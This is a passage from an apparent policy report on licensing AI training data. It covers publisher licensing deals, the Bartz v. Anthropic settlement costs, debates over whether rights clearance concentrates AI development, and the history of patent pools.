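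Synthetic data also brings new rights claims. Kandpal and colleagues excluded it from the Common Pile because nobody had established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text could carry an open licence. The Tamil team barred commercial frontier models from writing the answers its own model learned from, and used open-weight models instead. An audit later found that some frontier-model text had got in through public datasets. These claims come from a handful of AI companies, so a developer at least knows whose terms to read.

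Neither method can supply today's news. Chatbots answer questions about current events by fetching web pages, and Tobitt reports that 71% of the leading British and American news sites try to block the bots that do this. In January 2026, Anthony Katsur, who runs IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards group, urged publishers to "link arms" and block AI bots together, even if only for 72 hours. Fan and colleagues' removal of 1,158 news publishers suggests that a joint block would give publishers little leverage over pre-training. They would have much more leverage over chatbots' answers about current events, if the bots respected the block.

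## What does it cost to clear rights, and who has managed it?

Publishers that block AI crawlers often hope to license the same pages, and dozens have done so. Rob Kelly, who runs a newsletter about the business, has kept a list of publicly reported deals since January 2023. It had 91 deals in June 2026 (Media and the Machine, *AI Content Licensing Deals*, 2026) and 99 in September (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Logue's *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) also listed more than 90 in June.

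Most deals probably never become public. Kelly quotes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there are 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, which would mean several thousand in all. The guess is hard to check, but Digiday reports that Amazon claimed deals with more than 200 publishers, while Columbia University's Tow Center counted 13.

OpenAI is the largest known buyer, with 24 of the 91 public deals as of June, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. If those two have about 13 each, the three companies account for a little over half of the total. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025) shows that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon started later and all signed publishers within six months of one another. Anthropic had not announced any licence by June 2026, though one data supplier told Kelly that it had probably bought some privately.

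News organisations signed 48 of the 91 deals, music and audio companies 16, and owners of pictures and video 12. Nearly all the well-known sellers had already collected many works.

Contracts are usually confidential, so the number that are exclusive is unknown, but the best-known sellers deal with several buyers. Shutterstock appears on Kelly's list seven times, Wikimedia six times and Reddit five. Condé Nast had licensed material to OpenAI and Amazon before it signed a multi-year deal with Meta, reported on 30 November in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

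### Permission to train, or a live feed

Many of these deals have little to do with training. Some pay for reliable access to paywalled pages. Others let a chatbot fetch an article when a user asks a question, then summarise it or show a link. Sag thinks OpenAI's contracts with Axel Springer and News Corp amount to a fee for paywalled access plus a licence to deliver summaries.

A growing share of deals involves live access or attribution. Kelly counted 2 such deals out of 12 in 2023 and 11 out of 28 in 2024, and he projects 34 out of 36 for 2026. Getty Images, which had sued Stability AI over training, signed an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026 that covers the display of its pictures (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). British book and journal publishers are an exception because they still sell both kinds of permission. They have licensed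 text mining for more than a decade and training since about 2023, and they expected the number of publishers in the market to almost double in a year, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*.

A contract can cover both training and live access, so Kelly's figures don't show how many buyers paid for training. The labels are also unreliable, because developers have a legal reason to describe their licences as payments for access. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), by contrast, lists deals as proof of "robust and expanding licensing markets".

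### Who gets paid

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public data deals. Only 16 disclosed any amount, totaling $677.3 million. The largest reported deal with a publisher is News Corp's with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026). Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. Most buyers who disclosed their terms paid a fixed sum, and Jia and colleagues found no sign that the news contracts pay more if a model earns more.

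Six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Only one of the six disclosed how much they received, which was $2,500. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas similarly found payments to creators in seven of 24 major deals. A newspaper usually owns what its staff write, so a deal without royalties doesn't always take money from a copyright owner. But Reddit's users own their posts, and Reddit paid them nothing, though it had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024.

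The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* describes three tiers of publishers, based on more than 35 interviews and consultations. A few big publishers deal directly with a few AI companies, some smaller ones use new licensing marketplaces, and most receive nothing. The institute campaigns against monopolies and wants compulsory payment, but the publicly known deals fit its description.

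These deals don't show what it costs to clear rights with many separate owners, because the developers bought from sellers who had already collected the rights. The best evidence on that cost comes from a lawsuit.

### Half a million books

Anthropic agreed to the $1.5 billion settlement of *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave it final approval on 20 July 2026.

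Anthropic had no list of the books' owners, and had cited this as a reason not to allow a class action. The authors' lawyers in Bartz v. Anthropic and their experts spent thousands of hours matching Anthropic's files with other records, according to the lawyers' *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). The class included only books that had an ISBN or an Amazon product number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. That left 482,460 books, about 7% of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded, including duplicates.

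JND Legal Administration then looked for the owners, using addresses from more than 170 publishers, the Authors Guild, the Copyright Office, the agency that issues book numbers, Amazon and web searches. It wrote to 594,945 people and firms. The notices that didn't come back as undeliverable covered 99.5% of the books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The British Library had found no contact details for the owners of almost a third of the books it wanted permission for.

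Owners had claimed 54% of the books by 19 March and more than 91% by mid-April, after the deadline. The final total was 449,731 books, or 93%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that claim rates are usually far lower, averaging below 10% by some estimates. Only 350 valid requests to leave the settlement arrived on time, covering 1,802 books.

The lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20% of the fund, and later for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought even the lower sum would be a windfall and awarded $101.6 million, 3.75 times the value of the lawyers' hours at ordinary rates.

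| Item | Total | Per listed book |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | $1.5 billion | $3,109 |
| Lawyers' fees | $101.6 million | $211 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $2.6 million | $5 |
| Finding owners and handling claims (estimate) | About $15 million | $31 |

The administration cost $31 a book, less than Carnegie Mellon's $78 for each rare book and $200 for each title in its random sample. The $31 excludes the lawyers' work on the list of books. But even if the lawyers had spent all 34,382 hours they had worked or expected to work on the lawsuit clearing rights instead, that would be about four minutes a book, compared with four hours at the British Library.

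Several features of the case made the work cheap. Registration gave the lawyers names and dates for every book on the list, and web pages have no such records. Owners had a good reason to answer because they stood to receive about $3,000, and they filled in the forms themselves. The settlement also bound owners who never replied, so their silence didn't delay it.

The settlement isn't a licence, however. It ended claims over the past downloading and copying of the listed books, but owners can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, and it stated that none of its commercially released models had trained on them. The owners of 93% of the books accepted money for past copying, but this doesn't show that they would have agreed to training in advance, or agreed to it for $3,000.

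Owners outside the list got nothing, though they kept the right to sue. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, were among those who asked for a broader class, but the judge refused.

### Splitting the cheque

The money reached owners more slowly than the notices did. Bartz v. Anthropic class counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives a first payment of $2,203.56 for each claimed book, after fees and other costs. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled this payment, about 70% of the total, for the week of 23 November, fifteen months after the two sides agreed to settle. Anthropic's last $450 million was due by September 2027, but Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market listing brought the date forward.

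Each payment is for a book, so the author and publisher have to share it. For most books the default is half each, which gives an author about $1,100 from the first payment. Textbooks have no default because their contracts vary too much, so claimants must state the split they believe is right.

In October 2026 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association complained to the court about this arrangement. *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that some publishers were claiming 85 to 95% of the award, even where the rights had returned to the authors, who might have been entitled to all of it. Many authors no longer had their contracts, which didn't mention AI anyway, and hiring a lawyer would have cost more than they stood to gain. About three dozen people had asked the association for help, according to *Textbook and Academic Authors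 Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (PayAuthors, 2026). That is a small number, but the association says that educational authors make up about a quarter of the class.

If an author and publisher can't agree on how to split the money for a book, a court-appointed special master decides, and the administrator holds the money until then. Anthropic doesn't have to wait, because its protection from lawsuits covers every listed book whether or not the owners have agreed. In an ordinary licensing negotiation, an author and a publisher who both claimed the training rights would have had to settle their dispute before either could safely sell those rights. Class actions avoid that deadlock by leaving such disputes until after the deal.

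### Sag and Stratton on scale

Sag argues that licensing "does not scale" to the amount of text in a large language model. Developers can make a deal with Condé Nast because one contract covers several magazines, but few owners are like that. Nobody actively manages most of the other works on the web. The big owners also hold too little text. Sag and Yu calculate that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write Llama 3's training data. Sag also doubts that a collecting society could fill the gap.

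Matthew Stratton, formerly a lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, argued in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025) that licensing is feasible for one part of the market. He considers only the work of professional publishers and news organisations. The association has about 110 members, and a contract with a single large publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles, compared with about 190,000 in the pirated collection Books3. Stratton calls the difficulty of licensing every work on the internet a "red herring", because AI developers can pay for books without solving it first.

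Stratton's best example of clearing rights on a large scale is Dow Jones, which had reached AI agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers by December 2024. The agreements were for its news database, Factiva, which already had contracts with publishers, so the company had a head start.

Sag and Stratton can both be right because Sag mainly counts tokens, while Stratton counts contracts. The table below shows how much text the contracts might provide, assuming an average book has 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words.

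| Collection | Tokens | Share of Llama 3's 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 19 billion | 0.1% |
| Books in the *Bartz* settlement | 48 billion | 0.3% |
| Every copy Anthropic downloaded | 700 billion | 5% |

News would add somewhat more. Stratton cites Wukoson and Fortuna (2024), of the online publisher Ziff Davis, who found that fifteen news groups own about 10 to 13% of the pages in three versions of WebText, a collection OpenAI built for an early model. But WebText consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to, which probably favours news. Fan and colleagues took the sites that objected to AI crawlers out of a broader collection, then removed 1,158 news publishers and lost only another 4% of it. The news industry also has far more than fifteen groups. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of* describes the problem as a few developers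 needing to sign hundreds of thousands of deals with individual publishers.

Stratton's contracts would therefore probably cover about a tenth of the text for a model the size of Llama 3, or less. That text may matter more than its size suggests, because editors have checked it and developers value it highly. The rest belongs mostly to people whom no contract with a publisher would cover. The *Bartz* administration costs support Sag here. If a billion web pages each had a separate owner and cost $31 to clear, the bill would be $31 billion before any owner received a fee. That is less than the $50 billion in the earlier invented example, but still far more than the pages would be worth to the developer.

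Stratton's count also assumes that publishers can sell the right to train. Meta had found that individual authors generally held that right for books, and HarperCollins asked its authors to opt in one by one before it licensed their titles at $5,000 each. The number of permissions needed for professional books is somewhere between 110, one per publisher, and several hundred thousand, one per author. Publishers could reduce that number by putting AI rights into new contracts, but that wouldn't help with books already in print.

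Sag therefore has the stronger case about the open web. But the number of owners doesn't excuse developers from paying for newspapers and recent books, and a developer that objects to licensing those works is objecting to the price.

### Compared with the cost of computing

Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) estimated that the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement is almost nine times that. News Corp's contract is worth about $50 million a year. If fifteen news groups all charged the same, a developer would pay $750 million a year, though most groups are smaller than News Corp and would presumably get less.

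In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even with deliberately low wages, writing each model's data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

A rough calculation for Llama 3 gives a similar result. Its 15 trillion training tokens are about 11 trillion words. A writer who produces 1,000 words an hour and is paid $5 an hour earns half a cent a word, so the text would cost about $56 billion, or 330 times as much as the computing. At the *Bartz* rate of about three cents a token, it would cost even more.

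| Basis | Cost of 15 trillion tokens | Multiple of the $170 million computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half a cent a word for new writing | $56 billion | 330 |
| The *Bartz* payment per token | $470 billion | 2,700 |

Neither figure predicts what licences would cost. The *Bartz* payment reflected the damages Anthropic risked for piracy, and only registered books qualified. The cost of commissioning new text is closer to an upper limit on licence prices, since no developer would pay more for an old web page than for an equally useful new one. Most people wrote their reviews and forum posts for reasons other than money and lose nothing when a developer copies them, so many might accept much less than the wages for writing them again.

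The newest models probably cost much more to train than Llama 3.1 did, and their developers can generate some of their own text, so the ratio may have fallen since 2024. Kandpal and Raffel's main argument is about fairness. They think developers owe the people who wrote the data far more than they pay now, which could be true even if rights were easy to clear. A single owner could ask for just as much, so the size of the bill isn't evidence of an anticommons.

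## Does the cost of clearing rights concentrate AI development in a few firms?

The cost of clearing rights might keep a start-up out of the market even if OpenAI can pay it. The economist Christian Peukert expects licensing to leave AI development to a few large companies, because negotiating and auditing big content deals takes specialised staff and a lot of money, whatever the size of the buyer.

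### A cost that doesn't grow with sales

Suppose that every company selling a writing assistant must spend $6 million a year on clearing rights. Each customer pays $200 a year and costs $140 to serve, which leaves $60 for rights and all other expenses.

| Customers | Revenue | Left after serving customers | Rights cost per customer | Left after rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $10 billion | $3 billion | $0.12 | $2.994 billion |
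| 1 million | $200 million | $60 million | $6 | $54 million |
| 100,000 | $20 million | $6 million | $60 | Nothing |
| 20,000 | $4 million | $1.2 million | $300 | A loss of $4.8 million |

The largest company spends 0.06% of its revenue on rights. The smallest would spend one and a half times its revenue.

A start-up could raise the money from investors and pay it back as it grew. Abbott and Marar argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is a capital cost like any other, and that such costs don't keep new companies out when investors are plentiful and uncertainty is low. But a new AI company's prospects are rarely certain. If investors give a start-up a one-in-ten chance of reaching a million customers, that year's $60 million is worth only $6 million to them beforehand, and the rights cost would use up all of it.

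The harm also depends on how the $6 million is spent. Suppose that $5 million goes to licence fees and $1 million to lawyers, audits and preparing the files. The owner of an archive can sell the same copy again at almost no cost, so it would rather sell to the start-up for $100,000 than lose the sale. Abbott and Marar rely on this incentive when they say that owners will sell to large and small developers alike. The smallest company in the table would then have $100,000 left each year. A royalty of 3% of revenue would also spread the burden evenly, at $6 per customer. But most known deals are for a fixed sum, and a discount from the owner would not reduce the start-up's legal costs.

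Fragmented ownership raises those legal costs, since thirty contracts take more work than one. But a single large owner can charge high fees, and Thomson Reuters didn't offer Ross a licence at any price. In Galasso and Schankerman's study of patents, small firms also suffered most from large owners.

### Lawsuits and promises to pay for them

Copyright damages don't grow with sales either. A developer that copied 100,000 registered American books without a legal defence would ordinarily owe at least $750 for each, or $75 million, whether it had 20,000 customers or 50 million.

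Anthropic could afford a much larger sum. Within days of agreeing to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion, it announced that it had raised $13 billion, so the settlement was about 12% of a single funding round. Ross, by contrast, closed before any court had ruled on whether its copying was fair use.

Large companies can also take on their customers' legal risk. Microsoft and Google promise to cover business customers whom copyright owners sue over the use of the companies' AI products. In *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, calls this an anticompetitive weapon that only the biggest companies have. She overstates how few companies can offer such promises, since OpenAI and Anthropic, both far smaller than Microsoft or Google, announced similar ones in 2023. But a hospital or bank choosing a supplier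 will still ask whether the company could afford to keep its promise.

Legal risk sometimes favours new firms. Investors in a start-up can lose only what they put in, while Google could lose many billions, so a start-up may take legal risks that a large company's lawyers would forbid. The start-up Suno trained on unlicensed recordings, and it raised $250 million in November 2025 even though the largest record companies had sued it.

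### Rights that arrive with the users

Some companies get permission to train on their users' content when those users accept the terms of service. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, point out that Google's and Meta's terms let them train on what people post, and that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. A start-up would have to buy comparable material or scrape it and risk a lawsuit. Slater used to direct information policy at Google, which benefits from the limits on copyright that the article defends.

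Radsch also lists Microsoft, which has trained on material from LinkedIn and the code site GitHub, and X, which supplied its users' posts to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Most of the platforms changed their terms without explicitly telling users, and Meta let Europeans opt out only after complaints and legal action.

Several platforms also try to stop others from training on their content. X prohibits outsiders from using its posts to train AI, and YouTube's management has said that training on its videos would break its terms. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. No rival can match that collection, so the advantage of owning a platform is probably greatest for models that generate video.

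Abbott and Marar reply that anyone can scrape public posts, but that is true only while courts allow it. If Reddit wins its contract claim against Anthropic, other platforms could use similar claims to stop outsiders from scraping posts while training on those posts themselves. Carrier and Slater see the same danger with books. If developers may not use pirated libraries, each one has to buy and scan its own copies, whereas Google has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. Anthropic bought and scanned printed books, but by then it had raised billions of dollars from investors.

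Google has a further advantage because websites depend on its search engine. Radsch says publishers worry that if they refuse to let Google use their pages for AI, those pages will rank lower in its search results. The robots.txt figures from April 2024 are consistent with this: the sites that barred OpenAI held more than twice as much text as those that barred Google's AI crawler. OpenAI was also in the news more, so fear of losing search traffic may explain only part of the gap.

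Radsch calls these combined advantages "layered data power". A large company can draw on its own users' data, licensed archives, scraped pages and text written by its own models. Its products then record what people ask and which answers they prefer, which helps to train the next version. A rival that bought the same newspaper archive would get less out of it. Radsch makes a conceptual argument and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. Much of the advantage also has little to do with clearing rights, since a start-up couldn't obtain Google's search records even if copyright didn't exist.

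### Do licences shut out rivals?

Peukert fears that one company could get sole access to an essential archive, such as decades of journalism, through an exclusive contract or terms that amount to one. He predicts consolidation on both sides of the market, with a few publishers selling to a few AI companies. Smaller developers would be left with older and narrower data, their models would get worse, and some of the developers would close. The remaining companies could then charge users more and pay publishers less.

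Radsch shares much of this concern, but she found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare" in her review of the public deals. She concludes that bought data is unlikely to decide which AI companies win if sellers keep dealing with several buyers. She worries about arrangements that tie a seller to one company in practice. A publisher may receive credits that it can spend only on one company's cloud computing service, or may sign a confidentiality clause that stops it from comparing prices with other publishers. After Reddit made its deal with Google in 2024, Google was for a time the only major search engine that could show new Reddit posts, because Reddit blocked the others' crawlers.

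Peukert also argues that data goes out of date, so a company that bought one archive would have to keep buying. In a large experiment on a news site, he and his colleagues found that personalised recommendations stopped attracting extra clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader. This finding is more relevant to products that answer questions about the news than to training language models, which still benefit from old books and encyclopedias.

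He discloses that he belongs to VG WORT and GEMA, German collecting societies that could receive money under the kind of collective licensing he recommends. Google and GitHub have supported his research with money or data. These interests conflict, and neither explains why he expects licensing to favour large AI companies.

The Copyright Alliance, whose members are paid when developers take out licences, rejects the claim that a duty to license would stall AI and hurt competition. In *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential*, it attributes that claim to AI companies and their supporters, who it says tend to see copyright as an obstacle to technology. In another article, it writes that AI's continued development will depend on licensing markets, and again points to its list of deals. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta account for roughly half the known deals. The list shows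 that rich developers can buy licences from large owners, which Peukert accepts. To answer him, the alliance would need examples of small developers licensing the same archives on terms they could afford.

A few start-ups have licensed training data for images and music. Bria, which trains image generators only on licensed pictures, raised $40 million in 2025. That November, the music start-up Klay announced licences from the three largest record companies. However, picture agencies and record companies hold very large catalogues, so the start-ups needed few contracts. No start-up has built a leading general language model from licensed text alone.

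### California's AB 412

A California bill, AB 412, raised the same question about a different cost, finding out which works a developer has used. It would have required developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works in their training data and give owners a way to check whether theirs were included, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). The version debated in 2026 covered works registered with the US Copyright Office. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, said that it did not require developers to pay owners and "doesn't change copyright law at all", according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters.

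The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill from the start. In a letter to the state Senate, EFF (2026) argued that nobody could comply. The Copyright Office has no list that a computer can search in bulk. A magazine or photographer may register many works at once with little information about each, and an owner may register a work after the developer has searched for it.

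EFF also objected to the bill's definition of a developer, which included anyone who made a generative model available to Californians. The amended bill exempted universities and governments, but it still covered volunteers who adapt an existing model and give it away. EFF wrote that large companies would hire compliance teams and that the law would lock in their power. In 2025 EFF had gone further, predicting that Big Tech would celebrate a law forcing programmers to clear rights first. *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, raised a similar concern about start-ups.

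The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, testified against the bill. CCIA (2025) warned that it would be devastating for start-ups and small businesses. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had also told the US Copyright Office that getting consent for training at the necessary scale was "not feasible", as quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024).

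Large companies might oppose a rule that raises their own costs even if it raised their rivals' costs more. Their opposition suggests that they expected to lose more from the paperwork and lawsuits than they would gain from weaker competition, but it doesn't refute EFF's prediction. Arguing on behalf of start-ups also serves a trillion-dollar company's own interests.

EFF is right about photographs and forum posts, which usually carry no reliable ownership information. Its argument is less convincing for books, because the lawyers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* were able to list the registered titles among the company's files, though a volunteer couldn't have paid for the hours it took. Exempting small developers, or requiring them to list only large sources, would remove most of their disadvantage. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish a general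 summary of their training data.

The California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). The bill then stalled for the rest of the year, which EFF (2025) called a victory for innovation. Two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, but it was held in committee on 13 August (California Legislature, *Generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). The session ended on 31 August (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Because the bill never took effect, we can't observe whether it would have driven out small developers.

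### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR provides the nearest thing to an experiment. It took effect across the EU on 25 May 2018 and suddenly made handling personal data riskier and more expensive. *Privacy & Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, follows more than 27,000 popular websites to study the law's effect on the outside companies that websites use for advertising, audience measurement and similar tasks.

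A week after the law took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU, and were more likely to keep the large ones. Market concentration rose by 17% on a standard index that adds up the squares of companies' market shares, which gives big companies extra weight. Most of the increase came from suppliers that used personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share.

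Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of them to be withdrawn. The number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Abbott and Marar also cite studies that found less venture capital investment in European technology companies.

These results make it plausible that a costly data rule can favour large companies. But the overall rise in concentration disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely. A burden that permanently favoured large companies should have had a lasting effect on the whole market. Websites may instead have removed suppliers in a panic before the deadline and brought them back when few fines followed.

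Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites' consent requests did not account for the increase, although Abbott and Marar cite the article in arguing that Google, Amazon and Meta can get users' consent more easily. Websites seem to have trusted large suppliers more, or valued them too much to give up. The comparison with AI is therefore closer for legal risk than for the cost of clearing rights. A business buying AI software may prefer Microsoft because it expects Microsoft to survive a lawsuit, even if a start-up has cleared its data just as carefully.

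The GDPR governs personal data, and the suppliers in the study sold services to websites and did not train models. Nobody has yet measured how a change in copyright rules affected the number or size of AI developers.

### Why developers give up

Abbott and Marar offer the most direct evidence that data hasn't kept newcomers out. They cite the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who found that 17 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4 by November 2024, about 20 months after its release. Two of the five best models came from xAI and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, both founded in 2023. Abbott and Marar write for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a free-market research centre that generally opposes new regulation and has received large donations from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch.

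Abbott and Marar describe the market as open, but they assume that scraping remains available. They count Common Crawl and the Pile among the data any newcomer can use, though copyright complaints had already forced the Pile's removal. They also argue that new property-like rights over data would raise costs for small rivals, and Peukert predicts nearly the same effect from copyright licences. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the cost of rights already keeps companies out, and the evidence up to 2024 favours Abbott and Marar.

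Chatbot use is much more concentrated than model development. In December 2025, according to a marketing firm's figures cited by Abbott and Marar, ChatGPT had 61.3% of the chatbot market, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. Copilot also ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI and Google supplied the models for 88.5% of the market. Differences in access to data can't explain most of this concentration, because many laboratories had enough data to match GPT-4. OpenAI was early and became famous, while Google and Microsoft could offer chatbots to people who already used their software.

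When developers left the market or changed course, they usually gave other reasons than copyright. The table lists well-known cases, not a representative sample.

| Company | What happened | Main reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ross Intelligence | Closed its platform in 2021 | The cost of Thomson Reuters's lawsuit |
| Stability AI | Ran short of cash and replaced its chief executive in 2024 | Computing bills far above revenue |
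| Adept | Amazon hired its founders in 2024 | The effort of raising money to build its own models |
| Aleph Alpha | Stopped trying to compete with general models in 2024 | A European language model alone didn't justify the investment |
| 01.AI | Stopped training the largest models in 2025 | Only big companies could afford them |
| Udio | Settled with Universal Music in 2025 and stopped letting users download songs | The record company's copyright lawsuit |

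Stability AI is the most useful case because it faced both lawsuits over images and high computing costs. Getty Images and a group of artists were suing it, but computing costs were the more immediate problem. *Forbes* reported that the company had expected to spend $99 million on computing in 2023, and another $54 million on wages and other running costs, against revenue of $11 million. It would have been losing money quickly even if none of the images had carried any legal risk.

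Copyright had more influence on Ross and Udio, which made specialised products and depended on material from a few powerful owners. Neither had to search for thousands of small owners. A survey of failed companies would also miss people who never started a company because a lawyer or investor warned them about copyright, just as the interviews about patents could miss drug projects that nobody began.

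For the largest general models, computing and staff account for most of the known cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates the cost of developing four leading models. Computing hardware made up 47 to 67% of it, staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. The estimates exclude payments for data. By the end of 2024, Microsoft alone had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, about 20 times the $677 million that Jia and colleagues counted across all data deals with a disclosed value. Most deals had no disclosed value.

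The differences between countries also suggest that copyright isn't the main obstacle. Japan and Singapore both allow commercial training without permission, but neither has produced one of the leading general models. The United States has, despite more than 100 copyright lawsuits. Permissive law may still help a little, but developers also need chips, engineers and investors. The Swiss team behind Apertus, which respected publishers' refusals, relied on a public supercomputer that few start-ups could afford to rent.

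The evidence from China is harder to interpret. DeepSeek released a model in December 2024 that performed about as well as leading American ones, and said the final training run had used under $6 million of computing time. That figure leaves out research, staff and failed experiments. Abbott and Marar attribute the low cost to clever engineering. DeepSeek disclosed little about its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much it saved by not paying for rights. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required developers to respect intellectual property in training, so looser written rules don't explain the saving, though looser enforcement might.

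The cost of clearing rights explains little of the concentration among developers of general chatbots up to 2026, largely because most of them trained without paying for rights. It explains more in music and legal search, where a few large owners hold material that developers can't easily replace.

A rule requiring permission in advance could change this, especially for developers with small budgets. The invented $6 million rights bill would add 3.5% to the $170 million computing cost of Llama 3.1, but it would roughly double the cost of DeepSeek's final training run. Engineers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing, but that doesn't reduce the cost of clearing the rights to a book. If the law required those clearances, rights would become a larger part of the cost of entry as computing costs fell.

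## How well have patent pools and collecting societies solved this problem before?

Owners can make rights cheaper to clear by licensing together, so that a user signs one contract and pays one fee. American manufacturers formed their first patent pool in 1856, and songwriters have used collecting societies since the nineteenth century. But joint licensing also stops owners from competing on price, so users gain only if the savings from negotiating once outweigh the loss of price competition.

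### When one price is lower than two

In the earlier example, two owners who each held an indispensable permission charged 0.67 in total when they set their fees separately and 0.50 when they set a joint fee. Now suppose the two owners hold interchangeable archives, so a developer needs only one. If they sell separately, they undercut each other until the fee is close to zero, but if they sell together, they charge 0.50, which stops half the projects.

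Most real cases fall somewhere between these two, and *Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) models the whole range. In the model, a pool's effect on price depends on how much a licence adds for a buyer who already has the others. Suppose every project loses 0.10 of its value if the developer has only one of the two archives. Neither owner can then charge more than 0.10, because developers would do without an archive that cost more, so the separate fees add up to 0.20. A pool would raise the total price to 0.50.

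A regulator could ban harmful pools if it knew how much each patent added, but often even the patent owners don't know. Lerner and Tirole found a rule that works without this information, which lets every member also license its own patents outside the pool. In the example, the pool pays each member 0.25 per licence sold. A member could instead sell its archive alone for just under 0.40. The buyer would lose 0.10 of value but save slightly more than that, and the member would earn more than it does from the pool. The other member can do the same, and undercutting remains profitable until the price is back to 0.20.

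If both permissions are essential, the rule makes no difference, because nobody wants one licence without the other and buying the two separately would cost 0.67.

| Value a project loses without one of the archives | Total price, separate owners | Price, pool only | Price, pool whose members may also license alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
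| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Public Policy toward Patent Pools*, pointed out that the rule can fail if buyers want different patents from the same pool, or if the members quietly avoid undercutting one another, but they still thought the case for it was strong. They also described a study of 63 pools formed between 1895 and 2001. Pools that had faced no lawsuits, or had done better in court, were more likely to let members license separately. The theory predicts this if the lawsuits mostly targeted pools that suppressed competition.

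### Sewing machines and the New Deal

Elias Howe held a patent on the lockstitch, which almost every good sewing machine needed. In the early 1850s he demanded $25 a machine, about a quarter of the average price. Manufacturers with other essential patents sued one another until production stopped. In 1856 Howe and the three largest manufacturers, Singer, Wheeler & Wilson and Grover & Baker, pooled nine complementary patents. The fee fell to $5 for members and $15 for other firms, and by 1870 outsiders paid $3.

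The pool therefore lowered the price, as the theory predicts for complements. But Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that patenting fell while the pool operated, especially among its members. Sewing machine patents kept rising in Britain, which had no such pool, but in the United States they rose again only after the pool ended in 1877.

*Patent Pools and the Direction of Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2011) examined 4,576 American sewing machine patents and the designs that 170 new firms chose. Inventors turned from the lockstitch to the chain stitch, an inferior method that could easily come undone but that Howe's patent didn't cover. The study estimated that chain stitch patenting rose sixfold immediately after the sewing machine pool formed. Firms outside the pool had reason to avoid the lockstitch because they paid higher fees than members and risked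 a lawsuit. The pool started 15 of the lawsuits that reached a judgment, and its $10,000 legal fund was larger than most small manufacturers' annual sales.

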